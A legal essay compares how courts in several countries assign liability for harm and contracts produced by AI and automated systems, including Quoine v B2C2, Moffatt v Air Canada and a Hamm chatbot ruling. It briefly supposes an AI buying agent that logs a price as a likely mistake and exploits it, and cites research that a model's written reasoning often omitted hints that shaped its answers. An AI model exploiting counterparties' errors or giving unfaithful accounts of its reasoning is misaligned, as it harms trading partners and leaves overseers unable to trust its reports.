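Suppose a property company lets an AI system run a block of flats. The system sends a lift down with its doors open, and a visitor breaks her leg. The software's mistake injured her through a lift, which Lebanon's article names and which is plainly mechanical equipment in Egypt and the Emirates. A Colombian judge would ask whether running the lift is a dangerous activity, and could well say yes when an automatic system controls the doors. It would not help the company in any of the four countries that nobody can explain the error.

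The next day the same system writes to a bank that a tenant, Salma, is eight months behind on her rent. This is untrue, and the bank refuses her a mortgage. She has lost money, but no object has touched her or her property.

If she sues in Egypt, calling the program "mechanical equipment" will not help her much, because a program has no moving parts and the adjective suggests that the drafters had engines in mind. Arguing instead that the machine is the server running the program would be weak in both Egypt and the Emirates. The server worked perfectly, and by the same argument every false email would be harm done by a computer.

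The phrase "things requiring special care" is more promising. A court could find that a system able to write to banks without human review is dangerous because of its circumstances, even if a program that sorts holiday photographs is not. Judging danger by circumstances suits software rather well, because the risk of an AI system depends largely on what its deployer has connected it to.

Salma still has to show that a program is a "thing" under article 178 of the Egyptian code. Article 86 leaves rights relating to "intangible things" to special laws. She can argue that this wording treats intangible things as a kind of thing. The company can reply that the drafters wrote "intangible" when they meant intangible things, and did not write it in article 178. Article 86 is about property rights and doesn't settle the question of liability, but it makes the company's reading slightly more natural.

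Salma could compare her loss to harm from electricity and radiation. Electric current is not solid, but Egyptian courts have held electricity suppliers liable through the cables that carry it. Al-Fashni, an Egyptian civil lawyer, has studied harm from electromagnetic radiation, which also comes from devices. In these cases the victim can always identify a cable or transmitter as the dangerous thing, and that object physically affects the victim's body or property. Salma's loss came from how a bank clerk understood a sentence, so the comparison would help her less than it would help a victim whose equipment an AI system had overloaded.

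Egyptian judges might also hesitate to stretch the text. Al Tamimi & Company's *Doctrines of Exceptional Circumstances and Force Majeure* reports that the Court of Cassation once refused to adjust contracts that unforeseen events had made ruinous, because no text allowed it. The administrative courts accepted such adjustments, but they became available to everyone only when the drafters wrote them into the present code. Under article 1, a judge without an applicable text turns to custom, then to the principles of Islamic law, then to natural law and equity. But the fault clause applies to Salma's case, so article 1 is unlikely to give her a strict liability rule.

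Lebanon's wording is harder for a claimant to apply to software. The Arabic text uses *jawamid*, a word that also means solids, and software is not solid. The French version has "choses inanimées" (inanimate things), and the Lebanese code treats animals separately, so the drafters probably meant to distinguish objects from living creatures and did not mean to require solidity. The phrase "movable or immovable" still sounds like physical property, though, and the three examples given are all large machines. If a Lebanese court did accept software as a thing, autonomy would cause it less trouble than it causes a French court, because article 131 expressly applies even when the custodian has no actual direction or control at the moment of the harm.

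In the Emirates, Salma may not need the custody rule. Article 246 requires payment for "every act causing harm to another" from whoever committed it, and does not use the word "fault". Under article 247, liability for direct harm has no further conditions. If the harm came through an intermediate cause, she must show that the company acted wrongfully or intentionally, or that its act "led to the harm". She can argue that the company's act of letting an unsupervised system write to banks led to her loss. Article 254 counts an attack on a person's reputation or financial status as moral harm. A disclaimer on the company's website would not protect it, because article 257 voids any clause that excludes or reduces liability for a harmful act.

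Colombian law avoids the argument about things because the test is whether the defendant's *activity* was dangerous. Flying a delivery drone easily qualifies. Sending letters to banks is not dangerous in the sense of the 1938 decisions, whose examples involve people falling into ditches, and extending the rule to every activity that might cost someone money would leave little for article 2341 to govern. Salma would probably have to prove that the company was careless, which should not be difficult, since it sent letters about other people's debts without anyone reading them first.

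### Rulings and proposals

A Colombian decision on online banking seems to be the closest that any of the four countries' top courts has come to ruling on harm through software. Fraudsters had moved money out of a customer's account over the internet. In December 2016 the Supreme Court held that the bank bears the risk of such fraud unless it proves that the customer was to blame, because the risk belongs to a business from which the bank profits. The reasoning resembles the rule on dangerous activities in article 2356, but the customer had a contract with the bank, and the court did not have to decide how that article applies to software. Someone without such a contract could not simply rely on the decision. The harm also came from people, whose instructions the bank's program carried out, rather than from autonomous software.

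Scholars writing about AI and the custody clauses are still arguing about what judges could do. Abdou cites no Emirati judgment on software. The four decisions he cites on automated machinery and surgical robots are American, and he uses them to show that judges look for a human who could have supervised the machine. *المسئولية المدنية عن أخطاء الذكاء الاصطناعي في إطار سوق المال*, an Egyptian journal article by al-Ajami and al-Mutairi on AI errors in capital markets, examines competing theories of liability rather than settled law. A lower court may have decided a case about AI under a custody clause without anyone writing about it.

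### Abdou's custodian for autonomous AI

Abdou, who teaches private law at the University of Kalba in the Emirates, argues that victims have difficulty proving who was at fault when an autonomous system does harm. He wants courts to treat the system's operator as its custodian, so that the victim would only have to prove that the system caused the damage. He thinks the existing rule makes this difficult because an AI system consists mainly of algorithms, which are not physical, and because the operator does not really control something that makes its own decisions.

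Abdou argues that article 316 covers intangible things because it says "things" without limiting them to material ones, and a general word keeps its general meaning unless a text restricts it. Legislators in 1985 could hardly have foreseen intangible things that act by themselves. To address control, he replaces actual custody with "legal" custody. A patent owner controls something he cannot touch, since the law lets him use it, sell it and stop others from using it. Similarly, Abdou thinks an operator can have a legal duty to stop an AI system from harming others even if he is not steering it.

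He also proposes four measures that would need new rules. The authorities would register every AI system under a code like a car's chassis number, so that victims could find the operator. Operators would have to buy insurance, starting with operators of high-risk systems. A guarantee fund financed by operators would pay victims directly where neither liability nor insurance covers the loss. The law would cap operators' liability, as it does for shipowners, except when they cause harm intentionally.

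Abdou's reading of "things" is still possible under the new code, because article 271 uses the same word. That reading remains contested, and he accepts that classical scholars, including al-Sanhuri, confined the word to physical objects. His argument for legal custody is harder to make under the new code, because article 268 ties custody to actual control, the test he wanted courts to abandon. A judge who adopted his view would have to depart from a definition that the legislature has just written. Abdou submitted his paper in November 2025, a month after the government had issued the new code, but he discusses only the old provision, which was still in force.

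The operator may have actual control even when an AI agent acts autonomously. A company that owns the agent, gives it its tasks and can switch it off has real power over it, much as an owner has over a guard dog that is out of sight. The new code also lets a person exercise control through another and requires the owner to disprove custody. Abdou seems to have conceded too much to the idea that autonomy destroys control, and the new code's wording better supports the simpler argument that the operator has actual control.

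He also doesn't make clear whom he means by "operator". He describes a person who deploys the system, whether or not that person created it, but his footnote uses the EU AI Act's definition, which includes the provider, manufacturer, deployer, importer and distributor. His argument from ownership relies on the powers of the system's inventor. In Salma's case these could be three different companies, so a register would help only if the law first specified which of them to list.

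Abdou argues that autonomous AI meets the condition of special care because it is dangerous by nature. His example is a traffic-light system that could cause a disaster if a sensor failed, and he is surely right about that system. But he bases the general claim partly on the AI Act, which sorts systems mainly by their use and imposes few or no duties for most of them. The Act's approach supports judging danger case by case, as the Egyptian court does.

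The most serious weakness in Abdou's proposal is that operators could escape liability by proving an outside cause, such as a manufacturing defect or a programming error. A great many AI failures could be described as one or the other. The French court rejected the manufacturing-defect defence in the boiler case of 1896. Abdou expects operators of AI to escape liability more often than other custodians, which is why he wants the insurance and the fund. But liability insurance normally pays only when the insured person is liable, so victims would depend heavily on the guarantee fund, and the custodian would matter mainly as the person who pays into it.

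The fund may be the most practical part of the plan. Under a 2023 insurance decree-law, the Emirates' central bank can already require insurance for particular risks and set up funds to protect injured people, so the government could act without amending the code. Abdou's South Korean model is less convincing. That scheme guarantees the losses of companies that invest in robots, and he infers that these losses would include what the companies owe to victims. The cap would also protect an operator who was reckless but did not intend harm, which is hard to defend when the victim never agreed to take the risk.

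### Why the codes last

Egypt's legislature has tended to pass separate statutes rather than amend the Civil Code. A 1955 law introduced compulsory motor insurance, and the Commercial Code of 1999 covers a producer's liability for defective products. When the state wanted new rules on associations and foundations in 1956, it removed the subject from the Civil Code, where articles 54 to 78 are still marked as repealed. None of the articles on harmful acts is marked this way. Article 178 is subject to any special provisions, so a law on AI could override it without amending it. Other Arab countries also modelled their codes on Egypt's, which has probably made lawyers reluctant to change it.

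Lebanon has passed separate laws too, including a consumer protection law in 2005 and a law on electronic transactions and personal data in 2018. Politics has made larger reforms difficult. The country had no president from May 2014 to October 2016, or from October 2022 to January 2025. Under article 75 of the constitution, a parliament that meets to elect a president may do only that, and many deputies refused to pass ordinary laws until there was one. These vacancies and a financial collapse probably help explain why nobody rewrote the law on liability for inanimate things.

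The Emirates kept its code for forty years, with changes that Squire Patton Boggs' *Client Update on the New Civil Law in the UAE* calls largely incremental. Greenberg Traurig explains that parts of the old law had become hard to apply or had fallen behind business practice. The government could replace it quickly because it legislates by decree-law, without an elected parliament having to debate 1,422 articles. But it had other priorities. Chambers' *UAE Civil Transactions Law* lists pre-contractual conduct, disclosure, legal capacity, hardship and the assessment of compensation among the most significant changes, but not custody of things.

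In Colombia, judges have done much of the updating of the civil code. The 1938 decisions gave victims of cars and power lines a strong claim, which gave Congress one less reason to amend article 2356. The Constitutional Court has also reworded other articles. In 2005 it replaced the words for "masters" and "servants" in the article on employers' liability with those for "employers" and "workers". Professors at the National University published a draft of a new civil code in 2020, but Congress has not adopted it.

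## A Singapore ruling on mistaken trades between programs

Salma's dispute with the property company is invented, but Singapore's highest court, the Court of Appeal, decided a real dispute over contracts that computer programs made with each other overnight. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), five judges had to decide whether a trader could keep a huge profit from mistaken trades that nobody on either side knew about until they were over.

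### How the trades happened

Quoine ran an exchange in Singapore where customers swapped cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and ether. It also made about 98% of the trades that kept the market supplied with buyers and sellers, using a program that took its prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update this program, so it lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders for ether. Somebody had switched off the alert that would have reported the fault. Customers went on filling the old orders, and six days later few of those orders were left.

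B2C2, an English trading firm, used a program designed by its director, Maxime Boonen. The program calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Boonen had realised that it would fail if there were ever too few orders, so he gave it a fallback price for selling ether. He first chose a very high number, then 50 bitcoin, and finally 10 bitcoin for one ether. In April 2017 the market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

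The fallback price took effect on the night of 19 April. Two other Quoine customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, were trading with ether they had borrowed from the exchange. Its software constantly estimated the cost of buying that ether back, and the estimate jumped because so few orders were left. The software then treated their collateral as insufficient and bought ether for them at the best price available, which by then was B2C2's.

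B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, when the ether was worth some 12 bitcoin at the market rate. The trial judgment, *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019) in the Singapore International Commercial Court, refers to seven trades, while the appeal judges counted 13. Pulsar, one of the counterparties, sold about 3,000 bitcoin although it owned only 13.5, because the exchange's software didn't check whether customers could pay.

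At 6.15 the next morning Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract and breach of trust.

### Unilateral mistake

Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was "irreversible". Quoine pointed to a risk statement, posted on its website a month earlier, that allowed it to cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". The judges held that this was not part of the contract, because Quoine had not told its customers about the new term. That left its main defence, that the buyers' mistake made the trades invalid. The judges assumed, without deciding, that Quoine could rely on its customers' mistake.

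A contract normally binds people who misunderstood it, since otherwise anyone could escape a bad deal by claiming confusion. Unilateral mistake is an exception that applies when one side is mistaken and the other knows it. Singapore law has two versions. At common law, the contract is void, meaning that it never existed, if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew. Shutting one's eyes to the obvious counts as knowing. In equity, a body of rules that English judges developed to soften the common law, the contract is voidable, meaning that a court can set it aside, if the other party ought to have known of the mistake and also behaved unconscionably. In a 2005 case, customers had ordered laser printers in bulk from a website that priced them at $66 instead of $3,854. The court did not enforce the orders because the customers had known that the price was an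 error.

At common law the mistake must concern a term of the contract. In the leading English case, from 1871, a racehorse trainer bought new oats believing they were old. He could escape the contract only if the seller knew that the trainer thought the contract itself was for old oats. It was not enough for the seller to know that the trainer believed the oats were old.

### Whose knowledge counts

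The appeal judges first had to explain how a contract could exist when neither side knew it was making one. They relied on English decisions about a car-park ticket machine and about software that issued insurance policies. A business that sets up such an automatic process agrees in advance to the contracts the process produces.

Deciding whose knowledge counted, and when, was harder. Simon Thorley, the trial judge, reasoned that a deterministic program does only what its programmer wrote it to do, so a court should look at what the programmer knew when writing it. Four of the five appeal judges agreed, in a judgment by Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon, but they would consider what the programmer, or the person running the program, knew at any time from programming until the program makes the contract. Otherwise a trader could learn of the other side's mistake, leave the program running to profit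 from it, and escape liability because he had written the code in good faith.

The scholars Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik had argued, against Thorley's approach, that a programmer cannot know about a mistake that hasn't happened yet. They also thought it absurd that a firm could avoid the doctrine altogether by trading through programs. The majority answered that the programmer need only have had a *type* of mistake in mind. A judge should ask whether the programmer knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken person would accept the program's offer, and whether he was acting to take advantage of such a mistake.

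This test is hard for the party claiming mistake to meet, because a programmer who can honestly imagine one other reason for a strange trade, however unlikely, will usually defeat the claim. The requirement that the programmer take advantage of the mistake also seems stricter than the old common-law rule, under which a party lost if it knew of the mistake and kept quiet.

### The outcome on contract and trust

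The majority rejected the mistake defence because the exchange's software had bought ether at the best available price, as it was supposed to, and because it thought the buyers' mistake did not concern a term of the contract. The buyers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, which the majority considered a mistake about the circumstances, like the trainer's mistake about the oats. Thorley thought the mistake did concern a term, the price. His view seems more natural, because on the majority's reasoning a program that runs as designed can hardly ever be mistaken about a term, however bad its data.

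The other reason was that Boonen did not know of any mistake. He had chosen the fallback price mainly to keep his program running and to protect his firm if something unexpected happened. He did not know that the exchange was running out of orders. To know of a mistake, he would have had to foresee what the judges called a "perfect storm", which began with a forgotten password update and ended with forced purchases at his price. They considered the price opportunistic but not sinister. His email did not count against him, because he wrote it after the programs had made the contracts.

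Quoine had therefore breached its contract with B2C2 by cancelling the trades, but it won on the trust claim. Thorley had found that Quoine held its customers' bitcoin on trust, which means that the bitcoin was theirs and Quoine only looked after it. The appeal judges thought the arrangement was more like a bank account. A customer's balance was a figure in Quoine's database that did not have to match the bitcoin in its storage, and Quoine had warned customers that they might lose their assets if it went bankrupt. The judges left open whether bitcoin is property that can be held on trust. They also did not decide how much Quoine owed, since the trial had dealt only with liability. Thorley had refused to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin because the price of bitcoin had risen so much since 2017 that the order would have caused Quoine great hardship.

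### The dissent

Jonathan Mance, a retired judge of the UK Supreme Court, would have allowed Quoine to undo the trades. He agreed that the common-law version of the doctrine did not apply, but thought that judges should adapt the equitable one. He would ask whether a reasonable trader who knew what the programs did and what the market was like at the time would see at once that only a fundamental error could explain the deal. If so, the court could set it aside. Boonen's email showed that he had seen this himself. His firm was connected to 15 exchanges, so he could easily check that nothing extraordinary had happened elsewhere.

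Equitable relief is flexible, so a judge can refuse it where it would harm outsiders, such as an innocent buyer of the bitcoin. B2C2's program had sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades, but nobody argued that this should prevent the reversal. Mance also did not think Quoine's carelessness was decisive, because a mouse eating through a cable could have caused the same breakdown.

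The majority replied that the parties had chosen to trade through programs, knowing they would not see the terms first, and had not bargained for a right to review the result. A judge who reviewed it would be giving them that right afterwards. This is a good argument for trades on an exchange, where traders need to know that a completed trade will stand, and where Quoine could have kept a power to cancel by telling its customers about it. It is less persuasive for two businesses dealing directly, without an exchange's rules. Mance's test would not undo every trade at a surprising price, since a trade that a real market crash could explain would stand.

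### A program that learns or plans

The majority limited its reasoning to deterministic programs. Thorley had expected the law to develop further, particularly for a computer that could "be said to have a mind of its own". *Resolving Wrongs in Algorithmic Contracting* (Cheong and Zou, 2025) criticises the majority for sidestepping the question of truly autonomous systems.

Determinism may not be quite the right test. Engineers can set a neural network to always give the same output for the same input and still be unable to predict how it will respond to an input they haven't tried. Boonen's knowledge was informative because he had picked the price of 10 bitcoin and knew when the program would use it.

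Suppose Marta, who owns a chain of cafés, buys an AI agent from a software firm to restock her equipment cheaply. One night a wholesaler's website lists a €1,200 coffee machine at €12, and the agent orders 40 of them. The wholesaler refuses to deliver and pleads mistake.

The firm's engineers trained the agent to find low prices but wrote no rule about coffee machines or €12. They presumably knew that some very low prices are errors. If that general knowledge is enough, they count as having known about every pricing error the agent would ever meet, and the knowledge requirement excludes nothing. If it isn't enough, nobody knew about this error, and Marta can insist on her machines. The majority's test favours Marta, because the engineers expected most of the agent's bargains to be genuine and did not design it to exploit errors.

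Marta's position would be worse if the engineers had seen the agent repeatedly buy at obviously mistaken prices in testing and left it unchanged because customers liked the savings. They would then have known of this type of mistake and tried to benefit from it. But they work for another company, and the majority did not explain why a supplier's knowledge should count against its customer. The question did not arise for B2C2 because its programmer was its own director. If the agent had asked Marta about the price before ordering and she had let it continue, her own knowledge would be enough, because the majority's rule also covers the person running the program.

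An agent that plans its purchases may also record its reasoning. Marta might find that, before ordering, her agent logged that the price was probably a mistake and that it should buy before the wholesaler noticed. A human buyer who had thought this would lose, as the printer customers did, but under the majority's rule Marta could still win because no person knew of the mistake in time. Mance would not need the log to decide against her, because any café owner would see that €12 was a mistake for such a machine.

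In *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents*, Hoffman writes that companies can increasingly store and verify records of what an agent did, but that these records don't reliably explain why the agent did it. He cites Anthropic research in which planted hints changed the answers of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the model's written reasoning mentioned the hints only about a quarter of the time. If a lawyer questions an agent months later, it composes a new explanation, and may give a different one the next day. Hoffman considers the Singapore case relatively easy on the question of mistake because anyone could check Boonen's account against the software.

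Still, a line the agent wrote before placing the order is better evidence than an explanation it gives afterwards. A judge could treat that line like an unread email in Marta's inbox, as a sign of what a more careful owner would have known. In equity, the wholesaler would also have to show that Marta had behaved unconscionably, and the majority left open how strictly to read that requirement.

### What scholars would do instead

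Few of the commentators Cheong and Zou survey think courts should look only at the programmer's knowledge. Harsimar Dhanoa compares the programmer to a lawyer acting for a client, and thinks the court should have concentrated on what the contracting party knew, especially when that party chose a ready-made program. On that approach, the engineers' knowledge would not matter in Marta's case, but she knew nothing either. Lauren Scholz argues that when people hand key decisions to a program, the law should treat it as a kind of agent in forming the contract. Judges might then also treat information the program had as known to its owner. Jeannie Paterson and Elise Bant object that the label "agent" could help businesses escape liability for unexpected results. The question of whom an agent's acts should be attributed to also arises outside contract law, as in Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company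 Perplexity.

Vincent Ooi's proposal would be easier to apply. It makes whoever deploys the software bear the risk that it fails, unless it would be unreasonable for the other side to exploit an obvious mistake. The wholesaler would normally bear the loss from its faulty website, but could refuse to sell Marta 40 machines at a hundredth of their price.

Cheong and Zou would rely less on mistake and more on statutes against unconscionable dealing. Under the Australian Consumer Law, a court can condemn a "system of conduct" as well as a single transaction. American judges applying the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on commercial contracts that the states have enacted, require less unfairness in a deal's terms when the parties made it more unfairly, and vice versa. The Australian rule would suit a case against a firm whose agent regularly profits from other people's errors, because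 a court could look at the pattern without deciding what anyone knew at the time of a particular trade. It offers less to Pulsar, a professional trader caught in one accident.

Others see less need for change. Alexander Loke finds the majority's position on the common law consistent with the principle that a contract depends on what the parties appeared to agree. Zhai (2026) goes further in *Autonomous systems*, arguing that existing contract law is flexible enough for such systems, including their unexpected outputs. That may be so, but the Singapore judges disagreed about how flexible the same doctrine was even for a simple program.

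No later decision seems to have followed or limited the ruling. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on unilateral mistake in Singapore, still raises the question of whose state of mind matters when a non-deterministic system makes the contract with no human involved at that moment.

### The passenger called "not yet known"

A German judge has less need to consider the programmer, because the civil code already requires judges to interpret a declaration as its recipient could fairly understand it. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, applied this rule to a computer booking in case X ZR 37/12, *Flugticketbuchung unter Einsatz elektronischer Kommunikationsmittel* (2012).

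In September 2009 a man booked flights for two from Dresden to Larnaca on an airline's website. He hadn't decided who would go with him, so he typed "noch unbekannt" (not yet known) into both name fields for the second passenger. The form warned that the name must match the passenger's identity document and that customers could not change it after booking. The airline's system did not check names because that would have cost too much. It confirmed a seat for "Mr. Noch unbekannt" and took €365.42 for the two tickets. When the man phoned to give the name, the airline treated this as a forbidden name change. He flew alone and sued for the second fare and for compensation for denied boarding.

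The regional court in Dresden had held that there was a contract to carry a passenger named "noch unbekannt" ("still unknown"). The Federal Court disagreed. It held that the person or company using a computer system, not the system itself, makes and receives the declarations. Their meaning depends on how a human recipient may understand them in good faith and according to common usage, not on how the system is likely to process them. A person reading the form would have understood that the customer wanted to name someone later. But the airline had clearly ruled that out on the form, so the customer could not take an automatic confirmation as consent.

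The parties had never agreed on who would travel, so there was no contract for the second seat. The airline had to repay €182.71 and pay some of the man's legal costs. He got no compensation for denied boarding, since that requires a confirmed booking.

No human at the airline had read the booking when the system confirmed it, so the German judges had to imagine a reader. Mance did something similar, which the Singapore majority refused to do. But Mance's imagined trader helps a judge decide whether to undo a contract whose terms are clear, whereas the German reader helps establish whether there is an agreement and what it means. An offer of one ether for 10 bitcoin is clear, so the German decision alone would not have been enough to help Pulsar.

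Under separate German rules on mistake, someone who declares something he did not mean to declare can cancel if he acts promptly, whether or not the other side knew of the mistake, but must compensate the other side for relying on the contract. In January 2005 the Federal Court let an online shop cancel the sale of a notebook computer that a software fault had priced at €245 instead of €2,650. Marta's wholesaler could probably do the same without proving what she, her agent or its engineers knew. Pulsar would have more difficulty, because the software bought at the best available price, as intended, and German law generally ignores mistakes about the circumstances that led someone to make a contract.

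Judging a message by how a human reader would understand it works as well for a learning program as for a booking form, because the judge doesn't have to reconstruct what happened inside either. A court in China has since had to decide whether a chatbot's promise counts as a declaration of intent in this sense. But the reader needs context, which the airline's form supplied. Hoffman worries about two AI agents that close a single deal overnight, with no earlier dealings and no trade custom to show what an ambiguous phrase meant. He compares this to *Raffles v Wichelhaus*, the English case about a cargo on a ship called Peerless, when two ships of that name were making the same voyage. If two agents left an essential point unresolved in this way, a German court could find that there was no contract and order the return of any money paid, as in the case of the airline and its customer.

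## Company chatbots that misinform customers in Canada and Germany

The German airline's customer got no compensation for the second seat because the booking form had stated the rules. In a Canadian dispute over another pair of flights, the airline's chatbot had misstated the rules, and the passenger won.

### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because a close relative has died. The chatbot answered that someone who had already travelled could still claim the lower fare by submitting a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. But the answer linked to a page stating that the airline does not accept such requests after travel.

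Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for about 1,640 Canadian dollars and applied for the discount on 17 November, the day before the flight home. In February an Air Canada employee admitted that the bot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not refund the difference.

Moffatt, who had no lawyer, took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, and did not name a legal rule. Christopher Rivers, who decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation, the common-law wrong of carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and suffers a loss. This rule suits chatbot cases because it covers pure economic loss, which common-law judges are otherwise reluctant to compensate in negligence.

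Moffatt had to prove five things. Rivers found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer. The airline's own web page showed that the chatbot's statement was wrong, and Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline argued that the correct rule was on another page, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should trust that page more than the chatbot, or check one part of a website against another. For the same reason, he found Moffatt's reliance reasonable. Finally, he accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at such short notice at the full fare, so relying on the answer had caused a loss.

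The finding of carelessness is the weakest part of the decision. Rivers did not explain what a careful airline would have done, and he had no evidence of how the bot was built or tested, because Air Canada supplied none. In effect, he inferred carelessness from the bot's wrong answer. That seems fair when the defendant has all the evidence and offers none, but a company with good testing records could contest that inference more effectively.

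Damages for misrepresentation should put the victim where she would have been without the false statement. Rivers compared what Moffatt had paid with the bereavement fare an employee had quoted by phone, $380 for each of two flights, plus taxes and charges. He awarded $650.88, and interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02. The figures in the decision give a difference of $670.88, so two addition errors seem to have cost Moffatt $20.

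Moffatt ended up paying roughly the price the bot had led them to expect, but this rule will not always produce that result. If the bot had promised a free flight, Moffatt could have recovered only what they lost by believing it. To get the free flight, they would have had to show that the promise was part of a contract. A court in Hangzhou has since faced that kind of question over a Chinese chatbot's promise.

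### The "separate entity" defence

Moffatt's case is best known for the argument that a chatbot is a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, though Air Canada may not have made that argument explicitly. The airline argued, without giving a reason, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the bot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He considered the bot part of the website and Air Canada responsible for everything on it.

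The airline's defence would have failed however it was put, because a chatbot is not a legal person and an employer is normally liable for what its employees do anyway. A 2025 California act, AB 316, rules out a similar defence. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), it stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that others were at fault.

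Rivers's comparison with a web page leaves out an important difference, which is that a generative chatbot composes a new answer each time, while a page shows everyone the same text, presumably approved by somebody at the company. He may not have needed to consider this, because the bot may have picked from answers a person had written in advance. Air Canada did not explain how it worked, and the conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

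The decision carries little weight as a precedent. Rivers decided it on written submissions alone, and the tribunal may accept evidence that a court would not. Moffatt could enforce the order through the Provincial Court, but the reasoning does not bind any court, or even the tribunal's other members. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list of private-law scholars, Hedley (2024) called it a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially, though he expected many similar disputes. Other judges can adopt the reasoning if it persuades them, but the airline defended itself so poorly that the decision offers little guidance on how to answer a better defence.

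### Two doctors and their titles

The German case involved a better-prepared defendant and a higher court than the Canadian one. Aesthetify, a company in Recklinghausen, offers cosmetic treatments such as Botox injections. Its managing directors are two doctors known publicly as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". On 3 April 2025 somebody asked the chatbot on the company's website whether the doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and it said yes. In reply to two further questions, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and then in "aesthetic treatments", and each time it offered an appointment.

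Neither man had completed specialist training, and the last two titles do not exist in Germany. The website had never called them specialists. The clinic said that its contractor had trained the bot only on the clinic's own texts, which were accurate.

Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sent the clinic a warning letter asking for €260 in costs and a promise, backed by a penalty, not to repeat the statements. The clinic switched the bot off at once, then had it reprogrammed to answer neutrally when a question contained the word "Facharzt" (specialist doctor) and to filter that word out of its answers. The clinic admitted the mistake but refused to sign the promise or pay, so the association sued. The association has published the judgment.

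On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled for the association on every point. It prohibited the clinic from describing the directors in this way, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, and ordered it to pay the €260. The case started in such a senior court because a German statute sends consumer associations' claims of this kind straight there, according to the law firm HÄRTING.

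The association relied on the Unfair Competition Act, not general tort law. The Act prohibits misleading statements about a business's qualifications if they could lead consumers to make decisions they otherwise would not. The association did not have to find a patient who had believed the bot or prove that the clinic had been careless. Reprogramming the bot did not help the clinic, because German courts presume that a business that has broken this law may do so again, and generally only a promise backed by a penalty rebuts that presumption.

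The judgment awards no compensation. Since 2022 the Act has also let consumers claim damages, but only from a business that acted intentionally or carelessly. A patient with a botched treatment would also have to show that she chose the clinic because of the invented titles and would otherwise have avoided the harm.

### Why the answers were the clinic's own conduct

The Act covers only the "conduct" of a person or company. The clinic argued that its bot worked autonomously, by calculating probabilities, so no human had decided to give these answers. It added that nobody could establish whether the question, the training data or missing safeguards had caused them.

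The judges replied that people can also act through technical means. In 2021 the Federal Court of Justice had treated a website's software, which put contracts together from the user's answers, as the activity of the company behind it, although nobody there had decided what went into any particular contract. Likewise, nobody at the clinic had decided to call the directors specialists, but the clinic and its contractor had chosen to put the bot on the website and had decided how to set it up. The Hamm judges accepted that the contract software used text that people had written, and that the bot perhaps did not. They thought this made no legal difference, since both programs handled each request without human involvement. They thought the bot's opacity made no legal difference either.

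The clinic also argued that it could be liable only for failing to check the bot, and that it had no reason to expect these errors. German competition law imposes such a duty on people who create a risk that others will break the rules, such as the operator of an online marketplace where traders sell illegally. But the judges held that a chatbot is not a third party, so the clinic had broken the rules itself, whether or not it could have foreseen the answers.

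The judges reasoned that the clinic controlled the bot because it had fixed the problem easily. This is not very convincing, since filtering out one word shows only that the clinic could control one topic after a complaint, and HÄRTING considers it virtually impossible to foresee every answer a bot may give. The judges' other reason, that the operator sets the system in motion, is better because it also covers false answers that no filter would have caught.

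The judges also applied the duty to check, in case a higher court disagreed with them, and the clinic lost on that basis too. People considering cosmetic surgery want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, and the clinic advertised the specialist titles that other doctors on its staff held. A careful operator would therefore have expected the question, realised that the bot might invent an answer, and tested for it. This part of the reasoning is the most useful for negligence claims elsewhere because it explains what a careful company should have done, which Rivers never did.

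DLA Piper suggests that courts may in effect be holding companies strictly liable for what chatbots state on their websites. That fits both results well enough, but the reason for the Hamm decision had little to do with AI, since a German business can face an injunction for a misleading statement even if an employee made it in good faith. In the Canadian case, Rivers did require carelessness, although he asked for little proof of it.

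The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the case raised new questions about who a chatbot's answers should be attributed to. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the judgment as not final as of June 2026, and DLA Piper describes the case as on appeal. The Federal Court does not appear to have ruled yet. In *Liability for AI*, Eckert (2026) expects courts in Switzerland to reach a similar result under the Swiss competition statute and suggests the principle could extend to data protection and contract law.

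### What made both cases easy

In both cases a company had put a chatbot on its website to answer questions about its business. The questions had definite answers, which the company knew, and both companies admitted that the bot had got them wrong. It was also clear whom to sue. A contractor had built the clinic's bot, but the Act makes a business responsible for its contractors, so the association did not need to sue the contractor.

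If the clinic's bot had told a patient that a treatment would suit her skin, the association would have needed medical evidence to show that this was false, and the bot might have been right about most people with her skin. A passenger might also learn an airline's refund rules from a travel agency's chatbot. The agency runs the bot but does not make the rules, and may have copied them from an out-of-date page. Search engines face this problem constantly because their AI summaries describe other people's businesses, as in the case where the Munich regional court ruled against Google in May 2026 (LG München I, 2026).

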